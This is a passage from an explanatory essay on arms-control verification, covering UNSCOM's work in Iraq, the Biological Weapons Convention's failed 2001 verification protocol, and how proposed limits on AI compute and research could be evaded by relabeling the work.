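The skeptics had good reasons, which UNSCOM (1995) listed in an April report to the Security Council. The original design included expensive air filters for the building where the plant would keep animals, which made little sense if the plant was only going to feed them. Iraq said the filters were to prevent animal diseases. When inspectors asked for the ventilation plans of another building, Iraq said that page had been lost. Iraq also could not produce any public announcement of the plant, though it would supposedly have been one of the largest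 of its kind in the world. Iraqi officials had falsely stated on the purchase papers for one production vessel that it was going to a different site.

None of this proved what Al Hakam had made. In autumn 1994 UNSCOM reviewed all its evidence and tried to draw up a material balance of Iraq's equipment and growth media, according to the Iraq Inquiry, the British investigation of the Iraq war. Growth media are the nutrient mixtures in which laboratories grow bacteria. In 1988 a government import office had bought a very large amount, supposedly for hospital laboratories. UNSCOM's figures were approximately

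39 tonnes bought − 22 tonnes found in storage = 17 tonnes missing.

Iraq itself reported that its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate, the 1988 purchase would have lasted about 195 years, but the manufacturers guaranteed the material for only four or five. It came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, whereas hospitals normally buy packages of a kilogram or less because the material spoils quickly once opened. The shipment also did not include the types hospitals used most.

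Iraq said that it had ordered so much by mistake. It claimed that officials had sent the missing 17 tonnes to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed it and all the paperwork after the war. By this account, hospitals in regions without riots, such as Baghdad, had received none. Iraq also had not sent replacements to the affected hospitals, even though it had 22 tonnes in storage. It produced documents to support part of the story but later admitted that it had "recreated" them.

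Other purchases made it even less likely that the imports were a mistake. UNSCOM found evidence that Iraq had bought more growth media in 1989 and 1990, again in large packages. The health ministry kept ordering normal amounts through its own import office, including a few kilograms of two types only months after another office had bought more than two tonnes of the same material.

UNSCOM concluded that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had used the missing material to make biological agents. That wording was suitably cautious, because the balance could show that material was missing but not where it had gone. The drums, the forged documents and the design of Al Hakam made weapons the most plausible explanation.

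### How Iraq's story fell apart

Iraq abandoned its denials within a few months, as the table shows. Most of the dates come from UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995).

| Date in 1995 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Iraq submits a new "full, final and complete disclosure" that still describes ten people doing defensive research |
| 10 April | UNSCOM reports the missing growth media to the Security Council |
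| April to June | Other governments give UNSCOM further documents; Iraq refuses to discuss biology with its experts |
| 1 July | Iraq admits that it had an offensive program and produced agents at Al Hakam, but denies putting them in weapons |
| 4 August | Iraq repeats this account in a formal declaration |
| 7–8 August | Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons industries, leaves for Jordan |
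| 17 August | Iraq withdraws its declaration and admits filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents |
| 20 August | Iraqi officials direct UNSCOM to Kamel's farm, where it finds more than half a million pages of documents in a chicken house |

Kelly writes that Russia and Iraq both denied everything until an important defector gave a credible account. This is not quite right for Iraq, which first admitted the program five weeks before Kamel left, when UNSCOM already had the growth-media figures and documents from foreign governments. Even the second admission came before UNSCOM's chairman, on his way home, met Kamel in Jordan. Iraqi officials probably expected Kamel to talk and wanted to give their version first. They blamed him for hiding the program and said senior leaders had known nothing about it.

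Iraq was under pressure from sanctions as well as from the evidence of the growth media, which made it difficult to keep claiming there was nothing to admit. Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, said that his country cooperated only to get sanctions lifted, according to UNSCOM's *Ninth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995). He offered to discuss biology in late June if inspectors first declared their work on other weapons complete. UNSCOM's June report did not go that far, but Iraq found it positive enough to make the July admission.

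In July, Iraq also threatened to stop cooperating unless the Security Council made progress toward lifting sanctions by 31 August. It withdrew the deadline only after Kamel left.

### Why inspectors got further in Iraq

In Iraq, UNSCOM could choose its own sites and arrive without warning. It had a permanent base in Baghdad, helicopters and a surveillance aircraft. By October 1995 it was monitoring 79 biological sites, including 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies, and had made more than 150 visits since April. But in Russia the visitors had to negotiate for every site, and they had too little time to investigate important questions properly.

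Inspectors in Iraq could also use records from foreign suppliers. Iraq had imported much of what it needed, and it could not alter the records that companies and governments abroad held. These records helped most with missiles. A supplier provided delivery figures and engine serial numbers for the 819 long-range missiles that Iraq had imported, and UNSCOM eventually accounted for 817 of them. In Russia, the visitors had mainly their own observations, satellite images and what defectors told them.

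The political differences were at least as important. Iraq had lost a war and was under an embargo that the Security Council could keep in place. Russia had a veto in the Council, and the United States and Britain needed its cooperation on other matters. An agreement among major powers would be much more like the Russian case, so Iraq's inspections may be a poor guide to what such an agreement could achieve.

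Even with these advantages, UNSCOM was easy to mislead about the past. It inspected Al Hakam more than 20 times between April and October 1995 and had cameras there, but by then the plant was doing civilian work. Cameras were more useful for checking a clear rule about current activity. That year they helped inspectors catch Iraqi workshops using missile equipment after UNSCOM had ordered them to stop.

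In June 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council that it was confident it had "a good overall picture" of Iraq's chemical weapons. Within months it learned that Iraq had concealed the scale of a major nerve-agent program. Iraq had also falsified a material balance by claiming to have destroyed 89 missiles in 1991 when the real number was 83, which helped conceal that it had been making its own engines. UNSCOM later wrote in its *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999) that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for four years. UNSCOM had generally reached its favorable conclusions by taking Iraq's declarations at face value.

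The strongest evidence against the cover stories came from people or records outside the host's control. Defectors told inspectors which questions to ask, and suppliers gave them figures to compare with the answers. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspections before the 2003 war, said in a speech published by the Acronym Institute that he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors. Site visits helped when the buildings did not fit their stated purpose, as at Berdsk and Al Hakam, but even experts could disagree about what they saw. Official declarations were useful mainly because inspectors could catch contradictions in them.

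### The missing anthrax of 2003

Iraq said that it had secretly destroyed its biological weapons in the summer of 1991, without UN supervision. It said the order had been oral, and none of its officials could remember the exact date. UNSCOM therefore had no reliable figure for what Iraq had made or what it had destroyed. UNSCOM reported in 1999 that it could not present a material balance for biological weapons because there was "no firm basis for either side" of the balance.

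Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002, under a new organization, UNMOVIC. They resumed work on the old discrepancies, including one over anthrax. Iraq had declared about 8,500 litres, but UNSCOM had calculated that it could have produced about 24,000. "Was there more?" Blix asked that December, according to UN News' *Iraqi declaration leaves many questions unanswered, UN experts tell Security Council*.

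In January 2003 Blix reported that Iraq had left about 650 kilograms of imported growth media out of its latest declaration, enough to make some 5,000 litres of anthrax. Iraq had resubmitted an earlier document without the relevant table and with the pages renumbered, which Blix thought looked deliberate (The Independent, 2003). By March, a draft UNMOVIC report stated a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres of anthrax had survived and might still exist (Washington Post, 2003).

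The inspectors went too far with that presumption, but they still described the anthrax as something that might exist. American officials were less careful and turned estimates of past production into claims about present weapons. In January the White House press secretary cited estimates of what Iraq had probably produced and described the result as a massive stockpile that nobody had accounted for.

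UNMOVIC cautioned in its own report that issues could remain unresolved because convincing evidence was lacking, and that the evidence conflicted with Iraq's account in only a few cases. Blix told the Security Council in March that his teams had so far found no underground facilities for making or storing chemical or biological weapons. The United States and its allies invaded later that month and found no stockpiles.

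The Iraq Survey Group (2004), which led the weapons search after the invasion, found that Iraq had developed its own growth media in the 1990s to get around sanctions. It suspected that Iraq wanted to restart its biological weapons program one day. But it found no direct evidence that Iraq had used these media to make anthrax after 1991.

Missing growth media were good evidence in 1995 that Iraq had once made biological agents. Several independent facts supported that conclusion, and using the media to make agents would itself have been part of the violation. The missing media were weaker evidence in 2003 that Iraq still had weapons. Iraq could have used or destroyed them years earlier, or they could have spoiled, and those imported in 1988 were about ten years past the manufacturers' guarantee. The difference between UNSCOM's figure of 24,000 litres and Iraq's 8,500 was even weaker evidence,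 because UNSCOM's was an estimate of what Iraq could have made.

Iraq had forged documents and made false claims about destroying weapons, which made an innocent explanation hard to believe. In August 1998, it demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned weapons or declare that it had complied. UNSCOM reasonably refused, because Iraq controlled most of the evidence and was obliged to disclose it. But Iraq had destroyed the weapons in secret and could not document how much it had destroyed, so by 2003 it may have been unable to prove that they were gone.

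## Why does the bioweapons treaty have no verification?

The inspectors in Russia and Iraq needed special arrangements because the Biological Weapons Convention gave them no powers. Its drafters considered a way to investigate complaints but dropped most of it in 1971. Members later spent a decade trying to add declarations and inspections, until the United States rejected the result in July 2001. They are still discussing verification in December 2026, and the current proposal is to set up another group to work on it.

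### What the drafters left out

Britain presented the first draft of the treaty in Geneva in July 1969. It would have banned biological weapons, their use, and research aimed at producing them. A member that believed it had been attacked could ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate and report to the Security Council. A member that suspected secret production could go directly to the Council. Britain did not propose regular inspections, which it doubted could work for microbes.

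On 5 August 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted their own identical drafts, which left out the research ban, the Secretary-General's role and the ban on use. That month the British ambassador, Henry Hainworth, pressed them to restore the ban on use, with support from many other delegations. They refused, according to BWPP (2022), a network of non-governmental groups that follows the treaty. One argument was that repeating the ban could weaken the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which already prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons.

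Both governments had reasons to accept a treaty without inspectors. The Soviet Union had long refused to admit foreign inspectors and was about to expand its own weapons program. The United States had already given up its biological weapons and thought they had little military value, so it could tolerate some risk that others would cheat.

The treaty prohibits "development" but not research, and it does not define where research ends and development begins. This makes relabeling easier, because a government can do a lot of preparatory work and call it research.

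### A ban that depends on purpose

The first part of Article I covers biological agents and toxins whose type or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The second covers weapons and delivery equipment "designed" to use such agents or toxins in war or for other hostile ends.

This general-purpose criterion sets no maximum amounts, so an inspector would have to judge whether the type and quantity of material fit the owner's stated purpose. UNSCOM made this kind of judgment about Iraq's growth media, but few cases would be as clear. "Protective" purposes include vaccines and biodefense, so the Soviet Union could use defensive research as a cover story.

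In the 1990s some governments wanted to define the treaty's terms more precisely. The United States objected that fixed definitions could narrow the ban while the technology kept changing.

A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation, and the Soviet Union was one of them. Russia is the only member that has made a formal complaint. In 2022 it accused the United States and Ukraine of running a weapons program in Ukrainian laboratories, a claim that has been debunked. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation.

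In 1986 treaty members agreed to exchange information every year about high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. They added biodefense programs, vaccine plants and past weapons programs in 1991. These declarations are not legally binding and nobody checks them. The Soviet Union submitted declarations that hid its weapons program. In most years, fewer than half the members have submitted a declaration.

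### Ten years of repair work

The Gulf War drew attention to Iraq's biological weapons, and in 1991 the treaty's members asked a group of government experts to study verification from a scientific and technical standpoint. The experts evaluated 21 measures. Some could be done remotely, such as monitoring scientific publications or taking satellite images. Others required people on site to interview staff, audit records or take samples.

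Government experts reported in September 1993 that combinations of verification measures would strengthen the treaty, though some of the technology was not yet ready (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022, *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*). Combining measures was sensible because a satellite image of a fermentation plant shows little, but an auditor might notice that the plant has no customers.

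A special conference in 1994 set up a second group to draft a legally binding agreement. Its mandate was to consider "appropriate measures, including possible verification measures", as quoted by the treaty's small secretariat, the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2023). Revill and colleagues write that many Western governments later stopped using the word "verification" and spoke of "enhancing confidence" in compliance.

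Negotiations began in 1995. From 1997 the negotiators worked on a shared draft in which square brackets marked disputed language. By spring 2001 the draft was 343 pages long and had more than 1,000 pairs of brackets. The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, then wrote a 218-page compromise known as the composite text.

Tóth's draft had three main parts. Governments would have to declare certain sites, including biodefense facilities, high-security laboratories, vaccine plants, and some other places that produced microbes or worked with listed agents. Inspectors from a new organization would visit a random selection of declared sites. A member could also request an investigation of a site it suspected, declared or not, which was the draft's version of a challenge inspection.

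Random visits would have covered only declared sites, so only an investigation could have reached a weapons program at an undeclared one. Suppose a country has 10,000 sites that could be used for weapons work, declares 200 of them, and receives five random visits a year. Each declared site then has a 2.5 percent chance of a visit in any year, and the other 9,800 have none. An investigation of one of those sites would first require a reason to suspect it.

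An investigation of a suspected site would have needed a majority vote in the organization's executive council, so the accuser would have had to win over other governments, some of which might be allied with the accused or reluctant to offend it. But no single country could have vetoed an investigation, which made the draft's procedure considerably better than going through the Security Council.

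Hosts could use managed access to protect their secrets. Under the similar rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, they may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or limit inspectors to a number of rooms that the inspectors pick at random. A host that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way. A host that covers a control panel, for instance, might offer production records instead. During the random visits in Tóth's draft, the host would have decided how much access to give.

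### The American rejection

By July 2001, speakers representing more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states supported using Tóth's text as the basis for a final agreement, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*. On 25 July, India's ambassador said he still hoped to conclude the agreement at that session (Sood 2001, *Statement by Ambassador Rakesh Sood*). The same day, the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the text "even with changes".

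Mahley gave his reasons in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), starting with the number of sites. The United States alone had thousands of facilities relevant to the treaty, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. Almost any biological facility of any size could be diverted to weapons work. Governments would therefore declare a nearly random selection of them, and inspectors would visit a random selection of those. Most visits would also be to countries with large biotechnology industries, the countries Mahley considered least likely to cheat.

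Mahley thought more intrusive inspections would not have solved the problem. American officials had considered the most extensive inspections physically possible and concluded that even those would not produce useful, accurate or complete information. He did not describe the analysis behind this conclusion.

Mahley also thought the draft endangered honest participants. The United States had the largest biodefense program of any country in the talks, and declaring all of it would expose weaknesses and sensitive work. But if the rules exempted some biodefense sites, a violator could hide its program there. He saw no satisfactory way to decide which sites countries should have to declare.

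Inspections could reveal ordinary-looking details that were valuable to a company's competitors. A competitor might estimate the size of the company's market from a plant's total capacity, or learn how the company kept costs down from the way its equipment was arranged. Companies could use managed access to hide these details, but they would have to use it so often that they would look guilty, and inspectors might still work the details out.

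Mahley's two complaints, that the same visits would reveal too little about cheats and too much about everyone else, could both be true. A violator would expect inspectors and prepare for them, as the Soviet hosts did in 1991. An honest company would have real secrets on display and little practice at hiding them.

His argument was much weaker against investigations of suspected sites, which he barely discussed. When Pasechnik defected in 1989, Britain and the United States knew which institutes they wanted to see but had no procedure for getting in. Unlike random visits, investigations under Tóth's draft could have given them one. The two countries would still have needed to persuade a majority of the council, and the Soviet Union might have obstructed the visit anyway.

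The drug and biotechnology industries worried about trade secrets throughout the talks. Revill and colleagues quote Nikita Smidovich, a former UN weapons inspector, as saying that the industry never accepted intrusive inspections, "especially for routine on-going monitoring". Pfizer had already received Russian visits in the 1990s. But Evans Medical had cleared its name in Britain under managed access, so inspections did not always harm companies.

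### What the other governments wanted

Defenders of the draft thought an imperfect agreement was better than none. James Leonard, a former disarmament ambassador, acknowledged the draft's flaws at a congressional hearing two weeks before the rejection, but argued that completing the agreement would make the United States safer (U.S. House of Representatives, *Biological Weapons Convention Protocols*, 2001). Supporters hoped that regular declarations and visits would make cheating harder and give governments a better basis for asking questions, though they generally did not expect inspectors to catch every violator.

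Some of them also blamed the United States for the weaknesses it complained about. Mahley's statement partly supports this charge, because he acknowledged that the biodefense section already included several provisions the United States had demanded. He replied that strengthening the section would put too much at risk.

Other governments also objected. In May 2001 China, Cuba, Indonesia, Iran, Libya, Pakistan and Sri Lanka called for a return to the older bracketed draft, which would have reopened many of Tóth's compromises. Some countries wanted members to abolish separate export controls, such as those coordinated by the Australia Group, an informal group of governments, on materials for chemical and biological weapons. Poorer countries saw these controls as an obstacle to their own biotechnology, but the United States considered them essential and refused to give them up.

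One delegation even wanted the text to stop mentioning commercial secrets, because it believed they mattered only to "a few advanced countries". So the talks might have failed even if Washington had said yes. But the United States went further than the other critics and rejected the whole idea of a legally binding agreement of this kind, which shocked many people in the room, according to the Acronym Institute. In December the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the treaty's review conference adjourned for a year.

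### American work that looked offensive

On 4 September 2001, six weeks after Mahley's speech, *The New York Times* revealed three secret American biodefense projects. In Clear Vision, the CIA had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and tested it without live agent to learn how well it would work. Under Project Bacchus, a Pentagon agency had bought commercial equipment and set up a small production plant in Nevada to find out whether anyone would notice. The plant produced only harmless microbes. The third project was a plan to reproduce a strain of anthrax developed by Russian scientists and test the American vaccine against it.

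The United States had not mentioned these projects in its annual declarations. Officials told the newspaper that the need to keep such work secret was a significant reason for rejecting Tóth's draft.

Government lawyers had disagreed about whether Clear Vision was legal. Its supporters argued that its purpose was defensive. But the first part of Article I, which covers agents, allows protective purposes, while the second part, which covers weapons, has no such exception. Critics concluded that building a bomb was forbidden whatever the reason. Supporters could answer that a test model was not "designed" for hostile use.

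An inspector who came across the bomb or the Nevada plant would have heard that it was for defense. The Soviet Union routinely gave the same explanation for its secret laboratories. The American explanation was much more credible, because the projects were small and had produced no stockpile. But an inspector looking at one building would not have known enough about the whole program to judge that.

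Project Bacchus is perhaps the more worrying case for verification, because the agency assembled a working plant from ordinary purchases without raising an alarm. Iraq's tonnes of growth media stood out as far more than hospitals would need, but a program that bought only a little could have escaped notice.

### Why chemical weapons got inspectors

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a treaty can combine a general-purpose criterion with inspections. It bans toxic chemicals intended for prohibited purposes, whether or not they appear on a list. It also lists particular chemicals and sets amounts above which companies must report them. These lists and amounts give inspectors something definite to check, while the broader ban covers chemicals that the drafters did not think of.

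The table compares its main rules with those of the bioweapons treaty and the failed draft.

| | Bioweapons treaty today | Tóth's 2001 draft | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Annual, but not legally binding | Compulsory for selected kinds of site | Compulsory, partly based on listed chemicals and amounts |
| Regular visits | None | Random visits to declared sites | Routine inspections of declared sites |
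| Inspecting a suspected site | Complaint to the Security Council, subject to veto | Only if a majority of the executive council votes for it | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it |

The last row matters because governments often abstain when an accusation is politically awkward. Enough abstentions and votes against could have blocked an inspection under Tóth's draft, whereas abstentions help an inspection go ahead under the chemical treaty.

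Mahley argued that this model could not work for biology. The main ingredients of chemical weapons have commercial uses, but making them is economical only in a limited number of plants, and those plants need recognizable equipment to handle toxic and corrosive material. An undeclared plant would therefore be suspicious in itself, unlike an undeclared room with a fermenter.

He had a point about routine inspections, but the two treaties also differed for political reasons. The end of the Cold War and the Gulf War gave the chemical talks momentum, and the chemical industry accepted the outcome. Smidovich attributes this partly to "historical guilt" over the industry's involvement in chemical weapons. Biotechnology companies felt no such guilt. Dando and Whitby (2025), two scholars at the University of Bradford, still expect that the bioweapons treaty will eventually need declarations, visits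 and inspections like those of the chemical treaty.

Those inspections can confirm that a country has destroyed its declared weapons and still miss undeclared ones. In September 2017 international inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared. Six months later someone used a nerve agent from a family developed in the Soviet Union to poison a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian state. Challenge inspections were supposed to deal with undeclared weapons, but no member requested one in the chemical weapons treaty's first 25 years. Members are probably reluctant to request one because they may be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing.

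### The talks in December 2026

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when the treaty's members created a working group to find ways to strengthen the treaty. The group works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. According to CBW Events (2025), two diplomats leading the group's discussions on verification decided in 2023 that any system would have to be politically acceptable, technologically feasible and affordable.

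The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposes that another group develop compliance and verification measures, possibly including legally binding ones, and does not try to write a verification system itself. That group would consider compulsory declarations, on-site and remote methods, and ways to investigate accusations quickly. The measures would have to provide credible evidence of compliance or violations without harming national security or intellectual property. Negotiators could not satisfy both requirements in 2001, and the draft does not explain how their successors would.

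The secretariat would also grow from four people to seven. The organization that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention employs about 500.

In September 2025 President Trump made a more ambitious proposal. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not explain what data the system would use, who would run it, or what would happen if it found something suspicious.

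AI could plausibly help with verification by comparing scientific publications, purchase records and satellite images much faster than a small team of analysts could. It could perhaps notice a plant whose equipment did not match its stated work. But the treaty does not oblige governments or companies to provide the records, and someone on site would still need to explain a suspicious pattern. Revill and colleagues warned in 2022 that even excellent technology would be of little use without an accepted procedure for using it. They recommended a new expert study of verification methods and clearer rules for consultations and for complaints to the Security Council.

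By August 2026 the working group had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But these agreements are provisional until members accept the whole document, and the remaining disputes include some of the oldest, such as export controls. The United States questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the verification section. Iran and Russia have also objected in recent sessions.

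Delegates made some progress on verification when they all accepted a Dutch diplomat's proposal for what the new group should discuss. The group would start with prohibited activities, then turn to agents and their quantities, then equipment and means of delivery, following the structure of Article I. According to a United Nations transcript, he told delegates that he had kept the proposal general to avoid dictating what the experts should discuss. But it only sets an agenda, and governments had reached a similar point in 1991.

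The working group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, followed by the annual meeting of the treaty's members. The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the conference that created the group, warned in August that the process "risks imploding" if members cannot agree. If they agree and keep the timetable in the 2025 draft, the new verification group would report to the review conference due in 2032, unless members called a special conference sooner.

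## Which limits on AI can be evaded by renaming the work?

The bioweapons treaty bans work according to its purpose, so a government could defend almost any laboratory by claiming a permitted purpose for it. Governments could instead limit AI by capping things that inspectors can count, such as chips or operations. Renaming the work would do little to evade a cap on chips, but the cap would also affect everyone who uses AI for harmless purposes.

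The table compares five kinds of limit. It assumes that inspectors know about all of a developer's chips, because a developer could use hidden chips to evade any of these limits.

| Limit | What inspectors measure | Labels that could shelter restricted work | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban by purpose | The developer's intentions, judged from plans and results | Almost any, including product development and basic research | Low, apart from uncertainty about what is legal |
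| FLOP threshold per training run | Operations used to train one model | Fine-tuning, data generation, inference | Low for small developers; customers may wait longer for better models |
| Cap on chips or cluster size | How many chips there are and how they are connected | None for a cap on all chips; "separate projects" for a cap on each cluster | High, because harmless uses count too |
| Cap on the share of compute for capabilities research | Chip-hours spent on each kind of work | Safety research, product development, customer service | More capacity for customers now, but better models later |
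| Delay before new models may do AI research | Which model did which job, and how old it was | Testing, monitoring, safety research, ordinary programming | Low for customers; researchers work with older tools |

A ban based on purpose could, for example, forbid companies from developing superintelligence. Like the general-purpose criterion in the bioweapons treaty, it would cover methods that nobody has invented yet. But a company would have to prove that it was not pursuing the banned purpose, which may be even harder in AI than in biology. No country has a civilian use for tons of anthrax, whereas a more capable model is a better product whatever its developer intends, so a company that trained one would always have an honest commercial explanation.

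A cap on chips counts every chip a company owns, whatever it is used for. A company allowed 100,000 H100-equivalents therefore gains nothing by describing its research as customer service. But the cap also restricts anyone who wants more AI than those chips can provide. In an August 2026 report, IFP, an American think tank, made this objection to a proposed ban on AI data centers, arguing that it would slow AI research but also stop people from using new AI resources on other problems.

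A chip cap also lets the company divide its chips as it likes. It could turn customers away and move the chips that served them to research, which would speed up the work that governments wanted to slow. A cap on the size of each cluster (a group of chips connected closely enough to work on one job) would disrupt users less, but it would be weaker because developers can generate data and run small experiments on many separate clusters.

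### Why training thresholds have weakened

Existing rules mostly count the operations used to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that this is the most suitable way to pick out models for regulators to examine. Training compute correlates with capabilities, regulators can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. But Heim and Koessler called it an imperfect proxy for risk and advised against using it alone.

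The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. An American executive order, no longer in force, required developers to report models above 10²⁶. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that at the end of 2024 about 20 models appeared to exceed the European threshold and no known model exceeded the American one. Crossing either threshold brought extra duties, such as testing and reporting. Developers would have a much stronger reason to stay just below a threshold if crossing it were illegal.

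A developer can stay below a limit on training compute by dividing the training into stages. Developers usually begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and then fine-tune the model on a smaller set of selected examples. Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer pretrains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then trains it for another 4 × 10²⁴ and calls this fine-tuning. Each stage is under the limit, although the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

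Pistillo and Villalobos found it unclear whether the American order counted fine-tuning. They proposed counting it once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, because around that point performance improves by about 2 percent, which is statistically significant. The developer in the example would then be over the limit. The European law refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, which already leaves less room for this evasion.

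The 15 percent allowance now looks too generous because of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. A 2025 essay by the research group Epoch AI and writers from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a model that had received extra training in reasoning. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 percent and o1 scored 77 percent. On hard mathematics problems, the scores were 50 and 95 percent.

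Epoch AI's best guess is that o1's extra reinforcement learning used less than 10 percent of the compute of GPT-4o's pretraining, so a regulator using the 15 percent rule would have ignored it. OpenAI has not published the figures, and o1 also spent more time on each answer, so the training may not explain the whole gain. Still, an extra FLOP of reinforcement learning probably improved the model far more than an extra FLOP of pretraining would have, so a regulator who adds the two together could badly underestimate the model's capabilities.

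When European officials drafted their law, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute. By 2025 developers were increasing compute for reasoning training about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- or fivefold a year for pretraining. Even a limit based on what a model has learned can miss reasoning training. Pachocki's proposed common limits rest partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026) replies in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

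Distillation, training one model on another's output, creates a different gap. A smaller "student" model can learn a lot from a strong "teacher" with little compute. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities and needed only 3 percent of the compute. Regulators who count only the compute used to train the student miss the much larger amount used to train the teacher.

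Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators assume reusing a model cuts the compute needed by up to tenfold. A student model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would then count as having used up to 2 × 10²⁵, which is over the European threshold. They also recommend adjusting for model expansion, in which a developer enlarges an existing model instead of starting again, because this can save 20 to 76 percent of the compute. Both corrections require the regulator to know how the developer made the model, which a count of operations does not reveal.

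Some of the other work that improves models is inference, so a developer could truthfully call it that. Microsoft used the stronger GPT-4o to write training material for its phi-4 model. Epoch AI estimates that this took about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pretraining, an unusually large share. The European law counts the compute used to generate training data, but the American order did not. Epoch AI found that neither accounted for the compute that goes into reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning.

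Developers can also train a smaller model and let it work longer on each answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute for inference can make up for training with about 100 times less. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could then give answers about as good as those of a model trained with 10²⁷. Serving millions of customers this way would be far too expensive, but a company might pay for it when the answers help design its next model. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to take inference into account, though it is hard to see how they could do so before knowing how people will use the model.

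Training compute is still useful for deciding which models to examine first. Developers roughly settle the amount before they begin, and auditors can check it afterwards and compare it across companies. Epoch AI thinks the most capable models will probably still come from the developers that spend the most. But a developer that wanted to evade a hard limit on training compute could now move several kinds of work outside the count.

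### Why MIRI would count chips and also ban research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and the use of more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. Developers could do runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP only under monitoring. A run on 10,000 H100s for 100 days would use about 35 times the 10²⁴ limit.

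The separate limit on further training makes it harder to pass off a large run as fine-tuning. A developer could still declare less computation than it used, so the draft would also require anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to place it under monitoring. At 40 percent of their top speed, 16 H100s perform about 5.5 × 10²⁰ operations a day. They would take 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and about five years to reach the banned level. So a person with one unregistered cluster could do some AI work but would find it very hard to train a forbidden model.

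Counting chips would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to do more with fewer operations. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, then after three years a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. The draft therefore bans research that advances toward superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. An example of the second kind is research on better ways to train a model on scattered chips, which would let people combine clusters that are individually too small to register.

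Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, gives another reason to restrict research as well as training. If a rule only delays training runs, researchers keep improving their methods, and the unused improvements accumulate into what Lifland calls a "software overhang". Progress could jump once regulators approve a run, and other countries or companies could steal the improvements before then.

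The research ban in MIRI's draft is the part that a government could most easily evade by relabeling, because enforcing it again depends on judging purpose. Inspectors can count the chips in a cluster without asking what they are for, but they would have to judge whether a mathematician was working on superintelligence or on something else that uses similar mathematics. The ban does cover a gap in the chip limits, since much of this research needs few chips.

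### What counts as capabilities research?

A cap on capabilities research would limit part of a company's compute and leave the rest free for other work. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a company spends 66 percent of its compute on capabilities research before the cap and 20 percent under it. The share for customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, and the share for non-capabilities research, which includes safety work, rises from 4 to 11 percent. In a blog post on the proposal, Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. They expect that delay to be too little on its own and would use the year to arrange something more durable.

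Dean and Larsen count any compute that improves capabilities as capabilities compute, even if the work also improves safety. They put compute that serves customers but whose output is later used for training in a separate category, which they also count as capabilities. It makes up 2 percent of the total in their example. This rule would cover a company whose partner firm buys its answers and returns the best ones for training, provided that the auditor can trace the data.

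A cap on the percentage of compute used for capabilities research does not limit the total amount of that research, however well regulators define the term. A company that cut its capabilities share from 66 to 20 percent but bought enough chips to multiply its total compute by 3.3 would do as much capabilities research as before. Regulators would need to lower the percentage over time or also limit the total number of chips.

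The cap also gives companies an incentive to call capabilities research something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write a definition that would still work if companies adjusted or reframed their projects to avoid it. They also want a definition broad enough that cutting the compute for everything it covers would slow AI progress substantially. Experts should mostly agree on how to classify a project under it, even if they disagree about how much the project helps capabilities.

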